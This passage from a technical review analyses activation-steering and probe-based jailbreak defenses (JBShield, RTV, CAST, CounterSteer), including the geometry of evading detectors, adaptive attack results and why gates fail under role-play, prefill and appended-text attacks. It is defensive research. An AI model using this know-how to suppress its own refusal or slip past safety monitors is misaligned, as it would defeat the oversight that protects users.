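| Layer output | Layer output | 6% | 15% |
| Layer output | Residual stream | 6% | 23% |
| Residual stream | Residual stream | 100% | 48% |

When the vector was estimated in the layer output, where it was added made no difference on Falcon-Mamba and no statistically clear difference on Mistral. Estimating the vector in the residual stream gave much worse results. The push mostly broke Falcon-Mamba's text, and the automated judge counted broken text as a failure to refuse, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that the model gave a harmful answer every time.

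This result seems to conflict with the work of Arditi and colleagues and with CAST, which both induced refusal with vectors from the residual stream. The explanation is probably that such vectors work only over a narrow range of strengths. On Llama, adding a residual-stream vector 5% as long as the activation reduced attack success from 27.5% to 7.5%. At 10%, every answer counted as a successful attack, and more than a quarter of the answers were incoherent. Vectors from the layer output worked over a wider range, so their strength needs less precise tuning.

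The site also affects how much two concepts overlap. In Mistral, the cosine between the refusal direction and the direction that a role-play jailbreak adds to a prompt was 0.74 in the residual stream and −0.11 at the attention output. A defense that subtracts the role-play direction in the residual stream therefore also removes much of the refusal it is trying to add. At the attention output, it can change one direction with little effect on the other.

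### Directions that detect well and steer badly

Besides avoiding a coupled failure, a defense with two vectors can choose each one for its own job. The best vector for detecting harmful prompts may be a poor one for causing refusal, so a shared-direction design may have to compromise on one of the two jobs.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* found that its probe's direction detected harm well but didn't control refusal when amplified. It gives no figures for that test. The figures in its appendix are for the mean-difference direction, which had very different effects in Falcon-Mamba depending on how the researchers used it:

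| Use of the mean-difference direction | Prompts | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add it at the layer output | Jailbreaks | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Remove it from the residual stream | Jailbreaks | 98.0% | 95.0% |
| Remove it | Plain harmful requests | 10.5% | 41.5% |

Adding the direction caused refusals, and removing it from plain harmful requests prevented them. Other directions in the same subspace broke the model's text at the strengths needed for a defense.

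A small example shows how a good detector can be a bad steering vector. Suppose harmful and harmless activations differ by 4 on average in their first entry and by 1 in their second. The first entry varies a lot between prompts, with a standard deviation of 4, and the second varies little, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the two entries vary independently, the best linear detector divides each difference by the variance:

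weights = (4 / 16, 1 / 0.25) = (0.25, 4)

The detector relies mostly on the second entry because that entry varies less. The detector separates the two groups by 2.2 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 for the mean difference, (4, 1). But suppose the first entry determines whether later layers produce a refusal. A push of length 4 along the mean difference raises that entry by 3.9, while the same push along the detector's weights raises it by only 0.25. The cosine between the two vectors is 0.30, even though both come from the same data.

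Some of the models in the study showed this gap between detection and control:

- In Falcon-Mamba, the researchers could detect harm from a quantity called the step size, which controls how much each token changes the running state. When they replaced it with a constant, the model still refused about as often.
- In Codestral-Mamba 7B, a coding model with little safety training, a probe separated harmful from benign prompts perfectly. No strength of steering made the model refuse while its text stayed coherent. The researchers concluded that it had too little learned refusal to amplify.
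- In Zamba2 7B, which combines attention with a state-space design, one site had the opposite problem. Steering there cut attack success from 31.7% to 5.0%, but the probe fired on every safe prompt in a jailbreak template, even after the extra training that fixed the other models.

The last case matters particularly for shared designs, because a designer who found a good steering vector at that site and used the same site for the trigger would build a defense that refuses any safe prompt in a template.

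#### The prefill study

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, a prefill attack, which writes the opening of the model's answer, cut Qwen2.5 1.5B's refusals of harmful prompts from 100% to 3%. The attack couldn't affect the probe because the probe read the last prompt token, which comes before the words the attack adds. The perfect detection reported earlier therefore shows only that the probe separated ordinary harmful prompts from ordinary benign ones, not that it would withstand attacks that change the prompt itself. The probe was also sensitive to wording, giving an average score of 0.97 to harmful prompts like those in its training data but only 0.49 to harmful prompts in a different style. Training on more varied harmful prompts raised the lower score, but it also raised the false positive rate on safe prompts that sound alarming from 12% to 64%.

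At one fixed layer and strength, adding the harm direction during the answer restored refusal on 48% of harmful prompts, compared with 14% for random directions of the same length. The model also refused 12% of benign prompts. Other settings in the sweep described earlier restored more refusals on harmful prompts but also made the model refuse many more benign ones.

Steering also worked better early in the answer. Adding the direction over the first half brought refusal to 42%, about the same as adding it over the whole answer. Adding it over the second half at twice the strength brought refusal to only 6%. A defense that steers throughout the answer may therefore get most of its benefit from the first half.

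The study got better results by copying in the model's internal state from cases where it was refusing. This led to refusals on 74% of the attacked prompts, while a random control produced none. The result supports basing the trigger on harmfulness and the intervention on refusal. However, Kompella and Mahajan found in Sarvam-30B that adding the harm direction repeatedly caused refusals more reliably than adding their refusal direction. A direction's name is therefore a poor guide to how well it steers, and a designer has to test detection and steering separately in each model.

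#### Is steering needed once the trigger is separate?

A defense with a good enough detector can skip the refusal vector and return a fixed refusal message whenever the detector fires. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* compared this approach with steering, using the same detector for both. Both stopped every attack in the comparison. On a set of difficult benign prompts, the refusal rate was 46.3% with steering, 47.5% with the fixed message, and 32.5% with no defense.

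After steering, the model in this test refused 94% of the benign prompts that the detector had wrongly flagged. Steering could in principle reduce the harm from false alarms, because the model might still answer, but here it provided almost no such benefit.

Steering also worked less well in longer answers. Its strength was chosen using 64-token answers. At 256 tokens, attack success on Falcon-Mamba rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, and only 10.5% of the answers were coherent. No tested strength both stopped the attack and kept the text coherent at that length. A fixed message avoids this problem, but it makes the defense depend entirely on the detector.

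## How much harder is it to suppress two directions than one?

To defeat a separate-direction design, an attacker usually has to lower two projections instead of one. If the two directions are perpendicular, the activation has to move at most 41% further than it would to cross the larger margin alone.

### The shortest change that crosses both margins

Let u₁ and u₂ be the two directions, each of length 1, and let q be their cosine. Let m₁ and m₂ be the margins, which are the distances the two projections have to fall. The attacker needs the shortest vector d that, when subtracted from the activation, lowers both projections far enough:

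d · u₁ ≥ m₁ and d · u₂ ≥ m₂

Suppose m₁ is the larger margin.

1. The shortest way to cross m₁ alone is to move a distance of m₁ straight back along u₁. This also lowers the second projection by q·m₁.
2. If q·m₁ is at least m₂, the same move crosses both margins. Only the first margin binds, and the length is m₁.
3. Otherwise both margins bind, and the shortest d meets both exactly. Moving perpendicular to both directions would add length without lowering either projection, so d = a·u₁ + b·u₂ for some a and b.
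4. The two conditions become a + qb = m₁ and qa + b = m₂. Solving them gives a = (m₁ − q·m₂)/(1 − q²) and b = (m₂ − q·m₁)/(1 − q²).
5. The squared length is d · d = a·m₁ + b·m₂, so

length² = (m₁² + m₂² − 2q·m₁·m₂) / (1 − q²)

*Projecting onto intersections of halfspaces and hyperplanes* (Ouyang, 2020) gives the general solution to this problem, including the test for when only one condition binds.

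If both margins are 1, the length simplifies to √(2/(1 + q)):

| Cosine between the directions | Shortest change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 0 | 1.41 |
| −0.5 | 2 |

A negative cosine helps the defender most, because lowering one projection then raises the other and the attacker has to make up the difference.

#### The worked example

In the worked example, the gate's margin is 3 and native refusal's margin is 2. If both use the same direction, a move of 3 crosses both margins. The shortest move that crosses both when the directions are perpendicular is √(3² + 2²) ≈ 3.61, which is 20% longer. If the cosine between the directions is 2/3 or more, the shortest move is still 3, because moving that far along the harmfulness direction already lowers the refusal projection by at least 2.

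The result is very different for an attacker who targets only refusal and moves straight back along the refusal direction. If the harmfulness and refusal directions are perpendicular, the gate stays open and the defense adds 5 to the refusal projection, so the attacker has to move 7 instead of 2. If the directions have a positive cosine q, the same move also lowers the harmfulness projection and shuts the gate after a distance of 3/q, so the attacker has to move only the smaller of 7 and 3/q.

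| Cosine | Attack on both projections | Attack on refusal only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shared direction) | 3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 6 |
| 0 | 3.61 | 7 |
| −0.5 | 5.03 | 7 |

In this model, separation more than doubles the distance for an attacker who targets only refusal, but adds little for one who targets both projections. Tests with fixed jailbreaks, most of which target only refusal, therefore probably overstate how much separation helps against an adaptive attacker.

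These lengths also apply only if the attacker has to get past both protections. JBShield flags a prompt only when both of its tests pass, so an attacker only has to cross the smaller of the two margins. *Revisiting JBShield* identifies this rule as one of the defense's structural weaknesses.

### Adding more tests

If k perpendicular tests each have a margin of m, the shortest change that evades all of them has length m√k. Evading four tests therefore takes a change twice as long as evading one, and evading 100 takes a change ten times as long.

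The gain is smaller if the directions overlap. If every pair has the same positive cosine q, the length is

m √(k / (1 + (k − 1)q))

The required change never exceeds m/√q, however many tests the designer adds. The 11 refusal directions that Joad and colleagues extracted had cosines of about 0.5 with one another. Eleven tests with that much overlap would require a change of only 1.35 margins, compared with 3.32 for perpendicular tests, and adding more tests with the same overlap could not raise it above 1.41.

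More tests also mean more false alarms. Suppose that benign projections on each direction follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a harmful prompt has a projection of 6 on each. A single test that wrongly flags 1% of benign prompts has a threshold of 2.33, which leaves a margin of 3.67. Four independent tests that together flag 1% each need a threshold of 2.81, which cuts each margin to 3.19. The shortest change that evades all four is then 6.39, which is 74% longer than for one test. It would be 100% longer if the thresholds had stayed at 2.33.

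### Prompts reach only some activations

In the geometry, any change to the activation is possible, but prompts of a given length can produce only a finite set of points in that continuous space. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and each produces one activation at a given layer and position.

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that adding a steering vector almost surely produces activations that no prompt can produce exactly. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu also searched for prompts that would match steered activations in three models and found none that came close. By the same reasoning, almost certainly no prompt produces exactly the shortest change given by the formula.

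An attacker can use any prompt that moves the activation past both thresholds and still gets a useful answer, even if it isn't an exact match. The formula therefore gives a minimum distance, and the real distance may be much longer. Separation could stop the attack completely if every rewording that hides the harmfulness also destroys the request, but it adds almost nothing if the rewordings that lower one projection usually lower the other too.

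Distance also doesn't reliably indicate how many prompts an attacker has to try. Suppose each rewording changes a projection by a random amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. With a shared direction, a rewording gets past the defense if it lowers the projection by 3 or more. About 6.7% do, so an attacker needs about 15 tries on average. With two independent projections, a rewording has to lower one by 3 or more and the other by more than 2. The second drop has a probability of about 16%, so getting both takes about 94 tries on average. Separation makes this random search about six times as long, even though the distance is only 20% greater. The benefit would be smaller against an attacker who can measure the two projections and use them to guide the search.

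### Two layers still share one input

When the condition and refusal vectors come from different layers, the cosine between them is a poor measure of how hard it is to suppress both, because the activations at both layers depend on the same prompt.

Let x be the list of numbers that represents the prompt at the model's input. The two scores are

s₁(x) = c · h_early(x) and s₂(x) = v · h_late(x)

A gradient shows how much a score changes for a small change in each input number. If the two scores have gradients g₁ and g₂, a small input change δ changes the scores by about g₁ · δ and g₂ · δ. The formula for the shortest change still applies, but q becomes the cosine between the gradients, and each margin is divided by the length of its gradient.

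A small example shows how much this can matter. Suppose activations have two entries, harmfulness and refusal, and that a later layer adds the harmfulness entry to the refusal entry:

h_late = W h_early, where W has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1)

The gate uses c = (1, 0) at the early layer, and refusal depends on the perpendicular vector v = (0, 1) at the later layer. A harmful prompt has the early activation (6, 0), which becomes (6, 6) at the later layer, so both scores are 6, as in the worked example.

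If an attacker lowers the first entry of the early activation by 3, the early activation becomes (3, 0) and the later one becomes (3, 3). The gate shuts at 3, and native refusal fails because 3 is below 4. The attacker has defeated both with a change of 3, the same as for a shared direction. The gradients with respect to the early activation are (1, 0) for the gate and (1, 1) for refusal, and their cosine is 0.71.

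Conversely, if the later layer swapped the two entries instead, the same vector would have perpendicular gradients at the two layers. So the similarity between vectors at different layers doesn't reliably show whether they respond to the same input changes.

Real models may resemble this example, since there is evidence that they compute refusal partly from harmfulness. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that directions from different layers can be versions of the same mechanism. Removing several difference-of-means refusal directions, each from a different layer, stopped no more refusals than removing one. But when they chose directions that didn't affect each other, each additional direction they removed stopped more refusals, at least in Gemma 2 2B.

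An attacker doesn't necessarily face a separate obstacle at each layer a detector checks. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) tested HiddenDetect, which compares activations at several layers with a vector related to refusal. An adaptive attack got a harmful answer without triggering the detector 78% of the time on Llama 2 and 90% of the time on Vicuna.

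Some combinations of layers do make attacks harder. In Liu and colleagues' detector, lowering one layer's score often raised another's, which corresponds to a negative cosine between their gradients. The replacement defense in *Revisiting JBShield* relies on a similar conflict, and the strongest attacker against it succeeded only 7% of the time while using 13 times as much compute.

#### What gradients can predict

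Most of the evidence on gradients comes from image classifiers, where attackers make small changes to an image so that the classifier mislabels it. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared several arrangements of one defense. The cosine similarity between two arrangements' input gradients predicted almost perfectly how well an attack on one worked against the other.

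Perpendicular gradients don't guarantee that an attack on one model will fail on another. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found that some altered images fooled more than one image model even though the models' gradients were almost perpendicular. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and it may point in a different direction a short distance away. *TRS* (2021) proved that attacks transfer poorly between models if the models' gradients have low similarity and the models are smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly from one input to the next.

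A designer could compute the two gradients on many harmful prompts and treat a high cosine similarity between them as a warning. A low one wouldn't show that the design is safe, because gradients describe the effect of small changes, and replacing even one token is a large change for a language model. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (2019) trained image classifiers to have less aligned gradients, which made the combination more robust to attacks transferred from other models. Penalizing aligned gradients might also help when training two probes, though this would need testing on prompts.

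### Do several weak detectors make a strong one?

Security researchers have tried combining detectors for years, and the gains against adaptive attacks have mostly been modest, much as the geometry would suggest.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked three combined defenses for image classifiers. They measured how much they had to alter an image to get past each one:

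- One defense compared the classifier's output on the original image with its output on simplified versions. On handwritten digits, evading the full defense took 23% more alteration than evading its strongest component.
- Another combined a general classifier with specialists for commonly confused categories. It required 81% more alteration than a single classifier did.
- The third combined three detectors that different groups had designed independently. On small color photographs, the alteration needed rose from 0.11 with no defense to 0.18, and people still couldn't see it.

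One of the three independent detectors added little, because images altered to fool either of the other two also fooled it 92–96% of the time. Images altered to fool that detector fooled the other two only 18–21% of the time. This resembles the case in the geometric model where only the harder margin binds, because crossing it also crosses the easier one.

Combining layers of a single network looked more promising for a while. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) noticed that when an attack made an image classifier mistake a dog for a car, the intermediate layers still responded as if to a dog. They combined predictions from several layers and reported about 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small images.

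Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, then retested the method using its public code. They measured accuracies of 62% and 48% under the original attack, but only 11% and 14% under a stronger attack designed for this defense. The rule for combining the layers had made the gradients hard to follow, so the original attack had missed weaknesses. The intermediate layers had disagreed with the final output because the attack targeted only the final output. Similarly, a harmfulness gate could survive an attack on refusal only because the attack didn't target the gate.

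#### Results for language models

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested combinations of safeguards on Vicuna 7B, using an automated search that accounted for the whole combination. The table gives the attack success rates. Without safeguards, the rate was 74%.

| Combination | Best member alone | Combination |
|---|---|---|
| Probes at two layers | 73% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and a system prompt that encourages refusal | 73% | 76% |
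| Six safeguards, including both probes | 65% | 57% |
| The same six and a separate guard model | 3% | 2% |

None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member. Using all six safeguards together did help, but less than their separate results suggested. Only 47% of the harmful requests had got past all six when each was tested separately. With all six in place, the model also refused 82% of the benign prompts, compared with 8% for the undefended model.

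The poor result for the two probes isn't surprising, because neither blocked any of the prompts that the search had optimized against it. If a detector is very easy to evade, its margin is effectively zero, so adding it doesn't change the length in the formula. The guard model, a separate network trained to classify prompts and answers, provided nearly all of the full set's protection.

Combining detectors worked better when each was already strong. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) paired a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4's activations with a separate classifier based on a smaller model. They tested both on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe was almost as good as the separate classifier, and averaging their scores gave a lower attack success rate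 than either alone. The probe's scores also correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other.

Probes that used more layers also did better, and the best one, which used every layer, had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. The test exchanges were fixed, though, and nobody had written them to evade this probe. The researchers also chose the weights for combining the detectors using the test data.

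Stronger evidence comes from a later test in which people tried to break a deployable version. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, or 0.005 per thousand, compared with 0.019 per thousand for an earlier system without a probe. The newer system also differed in other ways, such as judging each answer together with its prompt, so combining detectors may explain only part of the improvement.

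In the deployable version, the probe checks all traffic and only the exchanges it flags go to the separate classifier, so an attack that evades the probe never reaches the classifier. The designers compensated by setting the probe's threshold low enough to flag about 5.5% of ordinary traffic, although the complete system refuses only 0.05%. A false alarm from the probe usually leads only to an extra check, so the threshold can be much lower than it could be if the probe had to refuse requests by itself.

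## What have tests under attack shown?

A full test of coupled failure would record separately whether native refusal, the gate and the added vector failed. Most studies report only an attack success rate, which combines all three. The attack on JBShield is more informative, because JBShield tests for a vector and then adds the same one.

### The attack on JBShield

Zhang and colleagues reported that none of their adaptive attacks on JBShield succeeded on Llama 3 8B. *Revisiting JBShield* tested a stronger attack on the same model, which got harmful answers past the detector 46.2% of the time on average across five setups and 53.4% in the most successful one. When the researchers rebuilt the detector with 10 to 50 example prompts of each kind, the attack still succeeded 44–64% of the time, so the weakness wasn't due to one poor choice of examples.

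These rates exclude requests for which the search produced no candidate prompt. In the best setup, this excluded 12 of 100 requests, so 53.4% corresponds to 47 of the original 100.

The researchers also tried suppressing each signal by itself. The table converts the results to counts out of 100 requests.

| What the attack suppressed | Toxic test fired | Jailbreak test fired | Undetected harmful answers per 100 requests |
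|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction | 92.8% | 100% | 6 |
| Jailbreak vector | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Toxic vector | 0% | 100% | 47 |
| Refusal direction and toxic vector | 0% | 100% | 47 |

Suppressing the refusal direction alone rarely got past the detector. Across five setups it succeeded only 1.0–6.1% of the time, and the toxic test still fired on more than 92% of prompts. This is surprising because the toxic vector and the refusal direction both come from comparing harmful and harmless prompts at the last token.

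The two vectors may differ enough, perhaps because they come from different layers, that an attack can lower the signal along one without lowering it along the other. Or the attack may have lowered a shared signal only enough to end native refusal. In the worked example, a drop of 2.5 ended native refusal but left the gate open. The cosine between the two vectors would help distinguish these explanations.

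The attack that suppressed only the toxic vector comes closer to measuring coupled failure directly. Its search targeted only the detector, yet about half of the prompts that evaded detection also got a harmful answer. It succeeded on as many requests as the attack that also suppressed the refusal direction. The coupling was strong but incomplete, since in a perfectly coupled design every prompt that evaded the detector would also defeat the model's native refusal.

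However, this experiment lacks a good control. Adding text to a prompt can weaken refusal for reasons unrelated to the toxic vector. The attack on the jailbreak vector doesn't rule this out, because it evaded that vector's test within a few search steps and so changed the prompts much less.

#### What happened to the steering

The combined attack also worked against the version of JBShield that steers, though less often. In the best setup, its success rate fell from 53.4% to 30.7%, and across all five setups it ranged from 23.5% to 30.7%.

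In that best setup, the toxic test never fired, so the defense couldn't have added the toxic vector. But the jailbreak test fired on every prompt, and *Revisiting JBShield* describes a version of the defense in which each test controls its own change. The improvement therefore probably came from subtracting the jailbreak vector, which the attack hadn't suppressed. In the design Zhang and colleagues published, the defense makes either change only if both tests fire, so the same attack would have prevented all steering.

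### Representation Trajectory Verification

The attack left an unusual pattern in the activations. At layer 18, the attacked prompts had projections on the refusal direction between those of harmless and harmful prompts. By layer 32, later processing had moved them back toward the harmful ones. The researchers built a new detector, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), to look for such mismatches:

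1. It measures the activation's cosine similarity with the refusal direction at three layers and the last five token positions, which gives 15 numbers.
2. From 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful prompts, it learns the average of these numbers in each group, how much they vary, and which ones tend to rise and fall together.
3. For a new prompt, it computes the Mahalanobis distance to each group and keeps the smaller one.
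4. It flags the prompt if that distance is larger than for 95% of the prompts it learned from.

The Mahalanobis distance counts a deviation as large if it is unusual for the group. With f for the prompt's 15 numbers, μ for the group's average and Σ for its covariance matrix, which records the variation from step 2, the formula is

distance = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Suppose two numbers each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both at a Euclidean distance of 1.41 from the mean. But the Mahalanobis distance is 1.03 for (1, 1) and 4.47 for (1, −1), because the two numbers usually move together but have opposite signs in the second point.

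RTV reads the direction that the attack suppresses, and that suppression makes the prompt look unusual. The limit on one-number tests doesn't apply, because a prompt can match benign prompts on one of the 15 numbers and still be unusual overall. RTV doesn't steer, though. It also lets plainly harmful prompts through because they resemble its harmful group, and relies on native refusal to stop them.

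At a false positive rate of 5%, RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield. At 1%, it caught 81%. Its AUROC was 0.99, which means that a randomly chosen attack prompt had a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one 99% of the time. It did worse on some older attacks:

| Attack | Caught by JBShield | Caught by RTV |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attack on JBShield | About 0% | 100% |
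| GCG | 98% | 88% |
| AutoDAN | 97% | 72% |
| PAIR | 77% | 58% |

JBShield has an advantage in this comparison because it uses examples of each attack in advance, which RTV doesn't need. PAIR is difficult for both to detect because its reworded prompts look much like ordinary ones. The harmless test prompts were everyday instructions, so the false positive rate could be higher on code, encoded text or other unusual but harmless prompts.

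#### The adaptive test of RTV

The researchers then tested RTV against an attacker who knew every detail of it. They tried two attacks on 100 requests each, which succeeded 4% and 7% of the time. Suppressing refusal still worked 95% of the time, but few of the resulting prompts also evaded the detector.

The stronger attack took an average of 514.5 search steps, 13 times as many as the 39.6 for the attack on JBShield. The search stopped at 600 steps, so most of the steps came from failed attempts, while successful ones averaged 181. A higher limit might raise the 7%, but because the successes came fairly early, the remaining requests may be much harder.

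The paper attributes RTV's resistance to a conflict at layer 18, where suppressing refusal supposedly moves a prompt away from the harmless group. This explanation is doubtful because the paper defines the refusal direction as running from harmless to harmful prompts, so suppressing it should move a prompt toward the harmless group. The reported measurements have the opposite sign, with harmless prompts positive and harmful ones negative, and the explanation mixes the two conventions. This inconsistency also makes it harder to know what the refusal-only attack on JBShield did to the activations.

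A mismatch between layers is a more plausible source of the difficulty. The 7% comes from one model and from attacks by the people who designed the defense. They note that Bailey and colleagues had bypassed Mahalanobis detectors on raw activations with attacks that altered the model's input numbers directly instead of choosing words. These experiments did not test that kind of attack on RTV.

### The write-site gate

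*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* tests a gate whose probe is separate from its refusal vector, so its results show whether separating the two protects the gate. In an adaptive attack on Falcon-Mamba 7B, the detector fired on all 100 attacked prompts. The attack success rate was 1.0%, compared with 15.0% without the defense.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the search accounted for the steering but kept the refusal vector always on, so it did not reward lower detector scores. Another test in the same study did target the detector, which fired on every harmful prompt before the attack and on none afterward. Attack success rose from 6.7% to 95.0%.

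The problem was that the detector averaged its evidence over the whole prompt, so other text could outweigh the harmful part. The researchers replaced the average with a weighted one:

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where each weight wₜ is proportional to e^(τsₜ)

Here sₜ is the harm score of one token, and τ sets how strongly the highest scores dominate. If four tokens scored 8, −10, −10 and −10, the ordinary average would be −5.5. With τ at 1, nearly all the weight goes to the first token, and the combined score is about 8.

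The new detector caught every attacked prompt, including prompts from a second search aimed at it. Both attacks only added text to the request, so they don't show what would happen if an attacker reworded the request itself.

Lowering the old detector's threshold also worked. The attack had moved the median score of harmful prompts from 7.8 to −7.7, below the original threshold of 0. Harmless prompts averaged about −24, and a threshold of about −18 flagged 1% of them. At that threshold, the detector again caught every attacked prompt, and the margin for a typical harmful prompt before the attack grew from about 8 to about 26. As in the worked example, lowering the threshold widened the margin, but here it flagged few harmless prompts because the two groups' scores were so far apart.

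#### When the gate fails and the vector still works

On Mistral 7B, a transformer, the adaptive attack weakened the detector even though the attack again targeted the steering. The gate then steered at fewer layers. The researchers compared the gate with always-on steering along the same vector, so we can see which part failed.

Over three runs, attack success against the gate rose from 3.7% with ordinary adversarial suffixes to 15.3% with adaptive ones. Against always-on steering, the adaptive suffixes succeeded only 2.3% of the time. The vector could still make the model refuse, but the gate often didn't apply it. Leaving the vector on wasn't practical, since the model then refused 69% of benign prompts.

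Estimates of how badly the gate failed depend on which safety classifier scores the answers. Those rates come from ShieldGemma. In a single run scored by Llama Guard 3, attacks succeeded 44% of the time with the gate and 42% without it, which would mean the gate gave no protection. The researchers trust ShieldGemma more here because Llama Guard can misclassify an agreeable opening as a harmful answer. But when they compared both classifiers with human ratings on Falcon-Mamba, ShieldGemma missed 10 harmful answers and Llama Guard missed none, so the 15.3% rate may be too low.

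The published DAN persona template, used without adaptation, produced a similar failure on RWKV-6, a recurrent model. The detector fired on every plain harmful prompt but on none of the same prompts inside the template. The attack success rate was 19.0%, and it fell to 8.0% when the researchers bypassed the gate and added the refusal vector anyway.

In both models the gate failed much as it does in the shared-direction example, although its probe and refusal vector were separate.

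### What steering adds to a detector

The write-site gate did no better than a fixed refusal triggered by the same detector, and results on other attacks further weaken the case for steering. The table shows attack success for three kinds of jailbreak. The detector fired on the harmful prompts in all three, so a fixed refusal would have stopped these attacks.

| Attack | Model | No defense | Write-site gate |
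|---|---|---|---|
| Dictated opening | Falcon-Mamba 7B | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Dictated opening | Mistral 7B | 96.0% | 15.0% |
| Role-play | Falcon-Mamba 7B | 81.5% | 30.0% |
| Role-play | Mistral 7B | 63.5% | 78.0% |
| Fictional framing | Falcon-Mamba 7B | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| Fictional framing | Mistral 7B | 96.5% | 81.5% |

On Mistral, steering made the role-play attack more successful. On Falcon-Mamba, 169 of 200 steered answers to role-play prompts opened with a disclaimer, but some then went on to help. When the researchers raised the answer limit from 64 to 256 tokens, the role-play attack's success rate rose from 30.0% to 55.0%.

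Subtracting a second vector, for the persona, lowered the rate on Falcon-Mamba to 17.5% in the shorter answers. This didn't work on RWKV-6 or the hybrid model Zamba2 7B.

If the detector has already judged a prompt harmful, steering therefore adds another way to fail. The better argument for steering is that it can work without a detector, as it did on Mistral when the gate missed prompts. Whether that is useful depends on how serious the side effects of always-on steering are.

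### CAST as a baseline

Chua and colleagues compared CAST with several other defenses on four published attacks. Besides PAIR and CodeAttack, they used PAP, which rewrites requests persuasively, and DeepInception, which sets them inside a story. Each cell gives the attack success rate without CAST and then with it.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 47.0% → 37.3% | 74.8% → 69.5% |
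| PAP | 65.5% → 48.8% | 72.8% → 68.8% |
| DeepInception | 24.5% → 21.5% | 63.7% → 57.0% |
| CodeAttack | 35.0% → 34.3% | 41.7% → 40.2% |
| Mean | 43.0% → 35.5% | 63.2% → 58.9% |

CAST takes its condition and refusal vectors from different data, tokens and layers, yet it stopped only about a sixth of the attacks that otherwise succeeded on Llama and a fifteenth of those on Qwen. None of these attacks was built to defeat CAST, so a design with separate directions can do badly even when attackers don't target it.

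Chua and colleagues didn't report the gate's decisions for each attack, so the rates don't show whether the gate stayed shut or the refusal vector failed. CodeAttack's rate hardly changed, which would fit a shut gate, because they had found that its prompts looked nearly benign on both the harmfulness and refusal directions.

The evidence is clearer that the gate opened on the wrong prompts. On Llama, refusals of the safe prompts in XSTest rose from 10.9% to 28.3%, and accuracy on grade-school math fell from 74.4% to 58.0%. A shut gate leaves the model unchanged, so the gate must have opened on many harmless prompts. On Qwen, refusals of safe prompts rose from 9.1% to 12.6%, and math accuracy fell from 80.8% to 76.4%. Each result comes from a single run, and CAST might have done better with different settings.

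#### The 100% on Falcon-Mamba

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports a much worse result for CAST, with attack success of 100% on all three kinds of jailbreak. The rate was this high because the model produced broken text that the judge counted as a successful attack, as happened earlier with residual-stream vectors on this model. This version of CAST used the researchers' own detector, which did fire on the harmful prompts, so this wasn't a coupled failure.

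Only 7–11% of the answers to harmful prompts were coherent. Answers to benign prompts, where the gate stayed shut, remained normal. So the detector worked, but the added vector failed.

Weaker steering helped, but even at the best strength the researchers tried, attacks with a dictated opening succeeded 41.0% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the write-site gate with the same detector. This difference isn't evidence about the effect of sharing a vector with the gate.

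### CounterSteer: steering without a gate

In *CounterSteer*, Russinovich (2026) tested a defense that has no gate to evade. The defense addresses a different problem, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that an AI agent retrieves. The agent may follow them as if they came from its user.

CounterSteer subtracts a vector associated with following such instructions. It does this at several layers, for every token that a tool returns, whether or not the text looks suspicious:

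h′ = ‖h‖ · (h − ασd) / ‖h − ασd‖

Here d is the direction, σ is the typical spread of projections on it, and α is the strength. The division and multiplication restore the activation's original length. If the activation h is (4, 3), d is (0.6, 0.8) and ασ is 4.8, the subtraction gives (1.12, −0.84). Restoring the original length of 5 gives (4, −3), whose projection on d is zero.

In the most demanding test, Russinovich gave the attacker the exact vector and strength and let the attacker's search run through the defended model, gpt-oss-20b. The attack succeeded in 2 of 52 cases (3.8%, 95% confidence interval 1.1% to 13.0%). The same attack text succeeded in 22 of 52 cases on the undefended model, where plain injections had succeeded in 26. Knowing the vector gave the attacker little help, though these searches could only add text to the end of an injection.

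A different adaptive attacker kept rewriting its injections against the live agent. The defense cut its success rate from 67.3% to 17.5% on gpt-oss-20b and from 73.0% to 18.8% on Qwen3 30B.

Some attacks still worked after the gate was removed. In another search, Russinovich tried 24 wordings for each of 18 cases and counted a case as broken if any wording worked. Attacks meant to make the agent call a tool of the attacker's choice broke 3 cases. Attacks meant to change a detail, such as an address, in a call the user did want broke 13 cases with the defense and all 18 without it.

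Attacks that succeeded in changing a detail were often worded as bland corrections, unlike the commanding instructions from which Russinovich had derived the vector. Whether the model would use the attacker's detail also became readable only when it wrote that part of the call, so steering the retrieved text may have been too early. An always-on vector can't fail because a detector didn't trigger it, but it can still be too weak or act in the wrong place.

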